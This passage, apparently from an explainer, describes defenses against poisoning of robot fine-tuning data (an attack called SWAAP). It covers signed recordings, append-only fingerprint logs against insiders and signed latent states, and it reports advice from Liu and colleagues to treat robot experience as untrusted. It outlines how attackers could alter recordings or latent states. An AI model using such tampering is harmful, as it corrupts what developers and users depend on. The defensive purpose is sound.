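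Signatures are more useful against attacks like SWAAP on fine-tuning data, in which the attacker may alter recordings after they leave the robot. If the robot signs each recording before sending it, an aggregation service can't change the recorded outcomes without making the signature invalid. This fails if the attacker controls the robot or its secret key, or alters the data before the robot signs them.

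To protect against an insider who can edit stored data, one team can store the recordings while another keeps their fingerprints in a log that allows additions but no edits. Changing old data unnoticed would then require access to both systems. The developer should also sign or recalculate any latent states derived from the recordings. Otherwise, an attacker could leave the images untouched and alter the latent states that the model trains on.

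Liu and colleagues recommend keeping execution logs, human corrections, simulated rollouts and trusted validation recordings separate before using them to update a world model. They also advise treating the robot's own experience as untrusted until someone validates it. Even a genuine, correctly signed recording can show a robot under attack. Validation takes time, so the model adapts more slowly to real changes.
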